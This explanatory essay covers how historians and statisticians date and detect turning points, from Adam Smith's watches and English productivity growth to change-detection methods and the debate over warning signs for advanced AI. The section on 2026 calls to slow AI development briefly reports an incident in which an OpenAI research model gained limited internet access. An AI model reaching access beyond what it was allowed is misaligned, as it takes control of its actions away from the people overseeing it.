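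Smith, too, had noticed rapid technical progress, though not in the industries that made the period famous. His main example was watches. He thought a watch mechanism that cost twenty pounds in the mid-seventeenth century could be bought for twenty shillings in his own time, a fall of 95 percent. *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2015) checked this against the values that owners gave for more than 3,200 stolen watches in London criminal trials between 1685 and 1810. After inflation, prices fell by 1.3 percent a year, or about 75 percent over a century. Allowing for modest improvements in quality raises the fall to 87 percent, not far from Smith's figure.

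Since most of the cost of a watch was labour and real wages barely changed, the fall in price roughly measures the rise in output per worker. Watchmakers' productivity grew two to five times as fast as that of British industry as a whole, depending on the estimate used for the average. So Smith correctly identified watchmaking as an unusually dynamic industry, though most modern histories of the period leave it out.

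Smith's discussion of wool, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (2016), is less forward-looking. He lists three great improvements, all already well established: the spinning wheel, machines for preparing yarn before weaving, and the mill that replaced treading cloth in water. A reader could not have learned from this passage that machines were about to transform cloth-making.

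The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a later chapter, *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley agrees that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo knew of the substantial economic advance of the previous two centuries. Mokyr agrees that nobody in 1815 could have known whether the progress in manufacturing was temporary. Contemporaries saw the change but could not know that it would continue. Wrigley considers that continuation the most important thing to explain about the Industrial Revolution, because earlier periods of faster growth had always ended.

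### How the transformer paper was received

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the *transformer*, a neural network design that processes all the words of a passage together instead of one after another. Nearly all large language models are now based on it. The paper presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate. The transformer beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than two points on a standard scale, and it was quicker to train.

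That year's main machine-learning conference accepted the paper for an evening poster session and gave its best-paper prizes to three others. According to Steven Levy's 2024 history of the paper in *Wired*, so many researchers crowded round the poster that security eventually had to ask the authors to leave. Specialists clearly saw that the work was interesting. The paper also proposed trying the design on images, audio and video.

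But a crowd at a poster is weak evidence that people recognised a turning point. As with the cables, we would need to know how many other posters drew crowds that year and had little influence. Much of the transformer's importance also came from later work. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design in 2018, and researchers then found that such models kept improving as developers made them larger. "The paper that made ChatGPT possible" is a narrative sentence, and nobody at the poster session could have known it was true.

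### Hindsight bias

People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked students to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The text was compatible with four outcomes, including victory for either side. He told different groups that different outcomes had occurred, and asked them how likely each would have seemed had they not known the result. Students who had been told an outcome tended to rate it as more likely than students who had been told none did, even though most of the groups had been told something false.

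Hindsight bias also affects people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The researchers could show this only because they had kept the original answers. Someone who now remembers sensing in 2017 that transformers would change the world may sincerely misremember what they thought.

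Hindsight bias can distort the study of turning points by making contemporaries look careless for missing signs that seem obvious now but were originally mixed in with many others that came to nothing. It can also lead historians to credit admired figures with foresight. Kennedy (2005), in *Significance of Smith's 'Unawareness'?*, finds little or no evidence that Smith was aware of anything like an industrial revolution, and suggests that this troubles readers who want *The Wealth of Nations* to be a book about capitalism.

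### Smoke without an alarm

Even people who recognise a change look to one another before they act. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, let smoke in through a wall vent, and recorded whether anyone reported it within six minutes.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
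| Three students, none in on the experiment | 38% of groups (3 of 8) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

In most groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to act as a student who was alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 percent of the groups.

The students who stayed may have suspected a fire but feared looking foolish, or they may have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no danger. Many of them later told the researchers that they had thought the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or air-conditioning vapour. The distinction matters for policy because better evidence would help people who misjudge the danger, but people who fear embarrassment need to know that others are worried too.

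Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, favoured embarrassment as the explanation. In a 2017 essay he used the experiment to argue that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. In his view, the alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels silly for going.

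Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that signs of approaching AGI would always be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess required less general intelligence than they had supposed. Other AI milestones have been disputed in similar ways. Yudkowsky added that experts judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools, and that this feeling may hardly change until shortly before AGI arrives. People who wait for clear signs before starting safety work would therefore start too late.

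A reasonable forecast can give no warning of an event, because it can stay the same right up to the moment the event happens. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more rolls, both at the start and just before the roll that succeeds.

Yudkowsky's historical examples are less convincing. In one, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. This is Wright's own recollection, from a speech he gave in 1908, after the outcome was known. In another, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at only 10 percent in 1939, and produced one three years later. But a 10 percent chance of a new kind of bomb is already a good reason to take precautions. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard took the possibility more seriously, early enough to try to persuade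 other physicists to keep their results secret.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that people often act on risks without anything like a fire alarm. In 1974, for example, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody was known to have been harmed. Researchers largely complied until participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines. It helped that the field was small, with about 140 people at the conference.

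#### The calls of 2026 to slow AI development

Events in 2026 partly tested the argument. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his call.

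These appeals contradict one prediction in Yudkowsky's essay, that the heads of major AI research groups would still be publishing articles mocking such fears when AGI lacked only its last piece. Not all of these leaders waited for an accident. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's pause in September followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

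Yudkowsky's central claim, that no sign would convince everyone, has held up better. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning companies' attempts to shape rules in their own favour. The action so far has also been modest. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

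Grace was therefore right that people can speak up and take some precautions without an alarm, but they may still need a shared signal before making larger sacrifices. A student in the smoke experiment only had to stand up and tell someone, whereas a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. The company needs to know both that the danger is real and that its rivals will slow down too.

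## How do historians date a technological turning point?

Historians of the Industrial Revolution have the hindsight that Adam Smith and his contemporaries lacked, but they still disagree by about two centuries over when sustained growth in England began. Since the 1960s, economic historians have moved the date from the late eighteenth century back towards 1600. They found better data, but they also changed what they measured and what they compared it with.

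### From take-off to gradual acceleration

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard early estimates of British economic growth in 1962. Nobody had kept national accounts in the eighteenth century, so Deane and Cole had to estimate output indirectly. As Harley explains in a review essay on their book, *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, they assumed that farming and most services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index in 1700, grew roughly in line with population. They measured the larger exporting industries by the volume of foreign trade, and other industries by tax records.

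The resulting index grew faster from the 1740s and faster again in the 1780s and 1790s, and the later acceleration looked like an industrial take-off. But Harley points out that the stand-ins produced both changes, because estimated population growth sped up in the 1740s and foreign trade grew faster in the 1780s. Deane and Cole's index of all manufacturing also more than doubled between 1770 and 1800, but their own study of textiles showed textile output rising by only a third.

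For the nineteenth century, Deane and Cole had better evidence on incomes, from censuses and the income tax. Because these incomes were in money terms, Deane and Cole had to adjust them for changing prices. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, reports that they used an unsuitable price index and greatly overestimated growth early in the century.

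Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates during the 1980s. Among other things, they corrected Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial output, which Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) discuss in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*. Hoffmann had data for industries making up only 56 percent of industrial output, and scaled all of them up to represent the whole. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the two industries that grew fastest.

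Suppose cotton and iron make up 12 percent of industry and grow by 5 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Total industry then grows by about 1.5 percent. Hoffmann's method would give cotton and iron a weight of 21 percent and put growth at about 1.8 percent. Crafts and Harley kept the weights for cotton and iron unchanged and scaled up only those for the other industries.

The table shows how far estimates of growth in total output fell.

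| Estimate | 1780 to 1801 | 1801 to about 1830 |
|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | 2.1% a year | 3.1% a year |
| Crafts and Harley | 1.4% a year | 1.9% a year |
| Broadberry and van Leeuwen | 1.5% a year | 1.7% a year |

Estimates of growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell even further. Charles Feinstein used Deane and Cole's figures to calculate that it grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1801 and 1830. Crafts puts the figure at 0.19 percent, using the newer output series and better data on working hours.

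These revisions also changed what historians believed about earlier centuries. Britain's income in the mid-nineteenth century is fairly well known. If it grew more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than historians had thought, it must have started from a higher level, so a good deal of growth must have happened earlier.

### Six centuries of output

To look for that earlier growth, Stephen Broadberry and co-authors estimated output for every year back to 1270 by counting what the economy produced. For farming after 1700, for example, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield and subtracted the grain used as seed and animal feed. For printing, they counted new book titles. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) reports that income per head grew by 0.20 percent a year between 1270 and 1700 and by 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and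 1870.

*Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) found almost no trend growth before the 1660s, so the four-century average of 0.20 percent does not reflect slow, steady growth. The main gain came from the Black Death, which killed nearly half the population and left output per person about 40 percent higher. Income then stayed near that level.

Crafts and Mills fitted a series of straight lines to the data and obtained these trends in income per head:

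| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% |
| 1663 to 1707 | 0.84% |
| 1707 to 1822 | 0.27% |
| After 1822 | 1.03% |

On these figures, growth began in the 1660s, slowed for more than a century and then sped up again. Crafts and Mills chose the dates of the breaks by eye, guided by Broadberry and co-authors' account, and checked that nearby dates did not fit better. David Greasley and co-authors extended the same data to 2011, allowed exactly two breaks, and dated them to 1582 and 1853.

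The straight lines are also an assumption. When Crafts and Mills fitted a flexible curve instead, the uncertainty was so large that they found no statistically significant difference in growth rates between any two periods. A straight-line model will produce definite dates even if growth changed gradually.

### A start near 1600

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, try to date the start of productivity growth, which need not coincide with a rise in income. After a plague, for instance, the survivors have more land each and can earn more even if their techniques haven't improved.

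Their main data are the wages of unskilled building workers and estimates of the population. The simplest version of their model is:

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, l the logarithm of the number of workers, a the logarithm of productivity, and φ a constant. The number α measures how strongly wages fall as the workforce grows. Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death to estimate α at 0.70, comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s.

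Suppose the workforce shrinks by a third. With α at 0.70 and no change in productivity, wages should rise by about 33 percent. If they rise by 40 percent, then under the model, the difference implies a productivity gain of about 5 percent.

Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and wages rose. By 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels, so the model implies no lasting gain in productivity over more than three centuries. After 1630, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between wages and population predicted.

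Bouscasse and colleagues fixed one change in the growth rate at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and used the data to estimate the date of another between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600. In the simple model, the change had a 59 percent chance of coming before 1640 and a 73 percent chance of coming before 1680. The evidence for 1600 was stronger in their more detailed models.

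The growth rates depended much more on the model than the date did:

| What the model includes | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 0% a decade | 4% a decade | 19% a decade |
| Capital as well | 0% a decade | 3% a decade | 16% a decade |
| Capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% a decade | 2% a decade | 5% a decade |

The last row allows for coal and steam power, which freed the economy from its dependence on land for energy. This counts as higher productivity in the simpler models, but as a change in the structure of the economy in the fullest one. The industrial acceleration therefore looks much smaller in the last row, although the history is the same. The researchers also revised their estimates. A draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) put growth after 1600 at 4 percent a decade, twice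 the rate they later published, but had the same starting date.

The date matters because it can rule out some explanations. Many economists have credited England's growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the power of the Crown and made property more secure. If productivity was already rising in 1600, the revolution may have helped sustain growth but could not have started it. The evidence is not conclusive, since the simple model still gives a 27 percent chance that productivity growth started after 1680.

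Other economists have reached different answers using other records. Gregory Clark estimated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to an error in an earlier version of Clark's series. The error created a false drop of more than a fifth between the 1540s and the 1550s.

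By a rough calculation, a seventeenth-century observer who had the same model and knew exactly what to measure would still have needed about 50 years to detect the change. In the model's simplest version, growth of 4 percent a decade began in an economy where temporary fluctuations of about 5 percent were normal, and longer-lasting shocks added about 3 percent of variation a decade. Total growth would have taken about half a century to reach twice the size of the usual variation from both sources.

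### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Economic output can show that something changed, but not which inventions were responsible. Patents describe individual inventions, and researchers have often judged their importance by how many later patents cite them. But the US Patent Office did not record citations consistently until after 1947, as the American Economic Association notes in a summary of newer work.

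Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of patents instead. A patent scores highly if it is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones:

score = total similarity to later patents / total similarity to earlier patents

A computer represents each patent as a list of its terms, weighted by how often they appear in it and how rare they were in earlier patents. The similarity of two patents is 0 if they share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". The phrase later became common, but it counts heavily in comparisons with Tesla's patent because it was rare in 1888.

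In this made-up example, each total adds up a patent's similarity to several others.

| Patent | Similarity to earlier patents | Similarity to later patents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New idea that others take up | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| New idea that others ignore | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Small improvement in a busy field | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

The successful idea and the ignored one have identical figures when their patents are new. Researchers need later patents to tell them apart, so with a five-year window they could not give a patent filed in 2026 its full score until 2031.

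Kelly and colleagues checked their scores against existing measures of patent quality and found that they were correlated. Well-known inventions also score highly. SIEPR's *Which revolution is more historic*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, lists the telephone, the light bulb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane among the breakthroughs. Their high scores are reassuring but only a partial test, because people remember those inventions largely for the work that followed them, which the score also measures.

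The number of high-scoring patents rises in three main waves. Electricity and transport drove the first wave, in the 1880s. Chemicals and electricity drove the second, in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications drove the third, after 1980. These are dates for new ideas that influenced other inventors. Factories and households may have adopted them much later, and some important inventions never appear in a patent.

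### Sudden jumps in technological records

The research group AI Impacts looked for a different kind of turning point, a sudden leap in what a technology could do. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search through 37 trends, including ship size, explosive power and the speed of transatlantic messages.

To compare such different things, the researchers converted each leap into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the longest bridge span grew from 400 to 500 metres over 50 years, and a year later someone built a span of 750 metres. At the old rate of 2 metres a year, reaching 750 metres would have taken 125 years, so the bridge arrived 124 years early. If the record had instead been growing by a constant percentage, it would have taken 91 years, and the bridge would have been 90 years early.

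AI Impacts counted a jump as substantial if it equalled at least ten years of earlier progress, and as large if it equalled at least a hundred. The made-up bridge is therefore a large jump on one reading of the trend but not on the other. The choice of trend also matters for real ships. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the tonnage of the Royal Navy's biggest warships made eleven jumps of ten to a hundred years from 1637 to 1876, if the researchers treat its earlier growth as linear or exponential. The jumps disappear if they extrapolate along a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

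Across all the trends, AI Impacts found that 63 events produced 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Ten events caused large jumps that held up clearly. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and a 1987 material that conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any before it.

These numbers do not show how common large jumps are. The researchers mostly looked at technologies that they or others already suspected of having made one, and AI Impacts warns in its notes on method (2019) that the sample is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. Measuring the true frequency would require choosing technologies at random before looking at their histories. AI Impacts treats its count as, at most, a loose upper limit for similar trends.

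A large jump is also not always pivotal. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship and is among the ten events. It lost money as a passenger liner, and nobody built a longer ship until 1899. The start of English growth, by contrast, had enormous consequences without a leap in any single year.

The conversion into years is also unreliable when there was little earlier progress. If productivity did not grow at all before 1600, even a tiny gain would equal infinitely many years of the old trend. If it grew by 0.4 percent a decade, which is also consistent with Bouscasse and colleagues' data, then a decade in which it grew by 2 percent would equal 50 years of the old trend.

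### Why electricity took forty years to raise productivity

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to explain how computers could be spreading through offices while productivity growth remained weak. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and by 1900 many people saw the technology's promise. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

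Part of the delay came from the design of factories. A steam engine typically turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, factory owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to rebuild it straight away.

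American manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of smaller electric motors. An economist looking for electricity's effect in 1900 would have found very little, even though the decisive inventions already existed.

Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. Crafts cites an estimate that it added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, although Watt had patented an improved engine in 1769. Engines were still too costly and too few to have much effect on national productivity.

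The electrical turning point therefore has several defensible dates. Someone interested in invention might choose the 1880s, when electrical patents surged, while someone interested in workers' output might choose the 1920s. David's comparison shows that weak productivity figures are poor evidence against a technology that businesses have only begun to reorganise around. It does not prove that every new technology has a forty-year delay, or that a technology with no measured effect will eventually produce an effect.

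### What the methods share

All these methods rely on later data. England's wages had to stay above the level the old relationship predicted, other inventors had to take up a new idea, and factories had to be rebuilt before anyone could measure the result. A jump in a record is visible at once, but historians still need later data to tell whether it mattered.

Researchers also have to choose a variable, such as income, productivity, wording or size, and a counterfactual, or what would have happened without the change. For English productivity, the counterfactual is the old relationship between wages and population. For a ship or a bridge, it is the previous trend, extended as a straight line or a curve. The February 2026 bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss depends on similar choices, because it is a change in one measure relative to a straight line through earlier models.

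More data can show whether a new trend lasted, but it cannot settle which variable matters or what would otherwise have happened. Even with complete records, a historian who wanted to know when productivity began to rise could date England's turning point to 1600, while one who wanted to know when incomes began to grow at a modern pace could date it to 1822.

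## How long does it take data to reveal a change of pace?

A historian dating England's turning point can use the whole series, including the centuries after the change. Someone living through a change has only the data so far, and has to decide after each new figure whether the pace is different. Statisticians treat these as separate problems. *Dating* a break means finding where it lies in a finished series. *Detection* means raising an alarm soon after a change, without too many false alarms. The *detection delay* is the time between the change and the moment an observer can reasonably conclude that it happened.

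### Dating a break in a finished series

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test for a change of pace in 1960. A researcher picks a date, fits one model to the whole series, and then fits separate models to the data before and after that date. If the separate models have much smaller errors, the pace probably changed.

Suppose growth in eight successive years is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4 percent. The average is 2.5 percent, and the squared distances from it add up to 10. With separate averages of 1.5 percent for the first four years and 3.5 percent for the last four, the squared distances add up to only 2. The test statistic divides this improvement by the remaining error per spare data point (eight years minus the two averages):

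F = (10 − 2) / [2 / (8 − 2)] = 24

If the researcher chose the date in advance, a statistic of only about 6 is enough to reach the usual 5 percent significance level in a series this short.

Chow's test is valid only if the break date was chosen without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists link to slower growth because a slowdown followed it. They cannot then use the test to check whether growth changed in 1974, because they picked the year after seeing the slowdown, and almost any noisy series seems to bend somewhere. Crafts and Mills chose their break dates for English incomes by eye, so Chow's test would not have been valid for those dates either.

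Richard Quandt proposed a way round this, also in 1960. The researcher calculates the statistic for every possible date and keeps the largest. But the largest of many statistics tends to be high even when nothing has changed, and for thirty years nobody knew how high it had to be to count as evidence. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected values for long series. For a change in one quantity, such as average growth, the statistic must exceed 3.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level if the researcher fixes the date at the midpoint, and 8.68 if the researcher searches the middle 70 percent of the series. If nothing had changed, a statistic of at least 8.68 would occur one time in 300 at a date fixed in advance, but one time in 20 after a search.

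Even the stricter values can be too lenient. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-coefficient model of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 and got a test statistic of 27. Under the standard theory, a statistic that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. When Hansen instead simulated data with no break, using the real series as a template, that probability rose to 10.6 percent, and the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

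Even when the evidence for a break is strong, its date can be uncertain. In the same lecture, Hansen found very strong evidence that US growth became steadier in the early 1980s, when its variance fell by about two-thirds. One common method put the break between the second and fourth quarters of 1983 with 90 percent confidence. Another method, whose inventors think the common one is overconfident about small and moderate breaks, put it between late 1980 and late 1993.

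#### Several breaks

A series may contain more than one break, and each extra break improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. The usual rule comes from Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron (1998), and *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) explains it. The researcher first tests whether there is any break. If there is, the researcher tests one break against two, then two against three, until an extra break no longer improves the fit significantly. Each test could find a break that isn't there, so Boldea and Hall recommend a 1 percent significance level for each of up to five tests, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive to 5 percent at most.

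*Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes an algorithm that finds the breaks in a series without checking every possible placement individually. Five breaks can be placed among 100 observations in about 71.5 million ways, but the series contains only 5,050 possible unbroken stretches. The algorithm calculates the error for each stretch, then finds the combination of stretches with the smallest total error.

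#### The end of the series

All these methods work worst on the most recent data, because they need enough observations after the break to estimate the new pace. Researchers usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of a series from the search. In a 20-year series, that means the search can't find a break in the latest three years.

Searching for a break closer to the end of the data produces more false alarms. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) simulated data with no break and applied a test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time. The rate was about 9 percent when the test searched to within three years of the end of a 54-year monthly series. It was just as high with ten years of data when the search stopped two years before the end.

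### Detecting a change as the data arrive

Factory inspectors faced a version of the detection problem long before economists did. From the 1920s they plotted measurements on charts and stopped the machine when one fell outside set limits. This method detects a large fault quickly, but it doesn't use the evidence in a long run of measurements that are all slightly too high. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) procedure, which adds up this evidence. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a running total.

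1. Choose the old pace, the new pace to look for, and the size of the usual noise.
2. Score each new observation by how much better the new pace explains it than the old one. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.
3. Add the score to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Without resets, years of ordinary data would build up a large negative total that new evidence would first have to cancel.

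Let d be the size of the shift and s the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the score is:

score = (d / s²) × (observation − midpoint between the old and new pace)

Suppose growth normally averages 2 percent with noise of 1.5 percentage points, and an observer is looking for a rise to 4 percent. The score is then 0.89 × (growth − 3). In this made-up run, the pace changes at the start of year 4 and the threshold is 4.6.

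| Year | Growth | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | −0.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.2% | −1.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 2.7% | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5.5% | 2.22 | 3.20 |
| 7 | 4.0% | 0.89 | 4.09 |
| 8 | 4.8% | 1.60 | 5.69 (alarm) |

The alarm comes with the fifth year of data at the new pace. No single year's data would have been enough to show the change, and growth was lower in year 5 than in year 2, before the pace changed.

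#### The delay formula

After the change, growth is on average d/2 above the midpoint, so the total climbs by an average of d²/2s² per observation. Statisticians call this quantity the *information* per observation. The delay is therefore roughly the threshold divided by the information. The average time between false alarms grows much faster, exponentially with the threshold, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out. An observer who will accept one false alarm per 100 observations can use a threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6. Together these give:

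delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / (d² / 2s²)

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that this is also close to the best anyone can do. He compared methods with the same limit on false alarms by their average delay in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that Page's procedure reaches the lowest possible delay as false alarms become very rare. George Moustakides later showed that the procedure solves Lorden's problem exactly, so no other method using the same data can do better by this standard. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates his result.

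The table applies the formula to annual growth figures with noise of 1.5 points.

| Rise in growth | One false alarm per 10 years | Per 100 years | Per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 41 years | 83 years | 124 years |
| 1 point | 10 years | 21 years | 31 years |
| 2 points | 2.6 years | 5 years | 8 years |

A change of pace half as large takes four times as long to detect. Tolerance for false alarms matters much less. Accepting ten times as many false alarms would cut a 21-year wait only to 10 years, while halving the noise in the data would cut it to about 5.

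More frequent figures help less than people might expect. If annual growth has noise of 1.5 points and the quarters are independent, annualised quarterly growth has noise of about 3 points, so four quarters contain the same information as one year. A better measure, or several independent ones, would help more.

These delays are first-order approximations, accurate only when false alarms are very rare. With a threshold of 4.6, false alarms would come several centuries apart in both 100-year examples, so an observer who accepts one a century could lower the threshold. A more accurate approximation then gives delays of about 10 years for the 1-point rise and 4 years for the 2-point rise.

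The formula also underestimates the delay because it assumes that the observer knows both the old pace and the new one. Suppose the observer has tuned the procedure for a rise in growth from 2 percent to 4, but growth rises only to 3. The new pace is then midway between the two, so the average score is zero and the total doesn't tend to rise. Tuning the procedure for a smaller rise avoids this problem but delays the alarm when the rise is large.

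Simulations based on actual economic data give delays of a similar order. Van Norden added artificial rises to Canadian productivity growth, which averaged 1.4 percent a year, and applied a test designed for breaks near the end of a series. The test needed about six quarters of data to have an even chance of detecting a rise of 1.4 percentage points, and about five years for a rise of 0.7 points. These figures understate the delay in practice, because the test was given the correct date of each break.

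### Productivity shifts that economists recognised late

The twentieth-century United States provides a real-world test of these delays. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the estimates that economists published at the time of two large changes in US labour productivity growth (growth in output per hour of work). Trend growth was about 3 percent a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5 percent in the 1970s, and nearly 3 percent again by the late 1990s. Yearly noise was about as large as these shifts. For a shift of that size, the delay formula gives a delay of about nine years at one false alarm per century, and the finer approximation gives about six.

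Economists took roughly five years to recognise the slowdown. The president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970, 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Academic economists did not begin to agree that there had been a slowdown until the late 1970s.

Economists now date the later acceleration to about 1995, but official and private estimates barely moved for several years.

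| Estimate published early in | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

In 1997, two years into the acceleration, all three estimates were the same as in 1995 or lower.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasters' behaviour: each year, the estimate of the trend moves 11.5 percent of the way towards the latest growth figure. If the estimate is 1.3 percent and growth comes in at 2.8 percent, the new estimate is about 1.5 percent. After a permanent change in growth, the rule takes nearly six years to close half of the gap between the old estimate and the new trend. This looks slow in hindsight, but a faster rule would have shifted the estimate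 too much with every temporary boom.

Part of the delay came from the statistics. In January 1997 the published productivity growth rate for 1996 was 0.7 percent, but within two years statisticians had revised it to 2.5 percent. The original figures showed productivity growth slowing since 1994, so even a skilled analyst would have had no reason to suspect an acceleration. In late 1999, just before the forecasters' estimates jumped, a change in how the government measured output raised past growth rates further.

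But revisions usually cause less uncertainty than the lack of data from later years. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, separated the two effects, measuring uncertainty by the expected squared error of the estimated trend. For output per hour, about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about a year's trend remained once all the revised figures for that year were in. After 12 more years of data, about a quarter remained. For a broader measure that also counts capital, the shares were just over three-quarters and just over a third.

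Because the uncertainty lasts so long, opinions about the past can reverse. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated the broader measure's trend growth in 2010 at 1.2 percent, later cut the estimate to 0.6 percent, and in 2021 raised it to 3 percent. Van Norden describes a similar case at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which published results from a model that classed US productivity growth as high or low. In September 2006, the model put the probability that growth had been low at the start of that year well under 10 percent. By December 2008 the probability for the same quarter was well over 95 percent, and 15 months later it was under 60 percent. Anyone who had announced a slowdown in December 2008 would soon have had to withdraw much of the claim.

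Economists recognised the 1990s acceleration nearly as soon as the noise and the early data allowed, so their delay is weak evidence that they were careless. The delay does mean that several years of unchanged official estimates were poor evidence that the trend had stayed the same.

### How late recessions are dated

Economists recognise recessions late, even though recessions are larger and sharper than most changes in productivity growth and there are monthly data on jobs, incomes and spending. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, names the month in which the US economy peaked before each recession and the month in which it reached its lowest point. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the committee's announcements.

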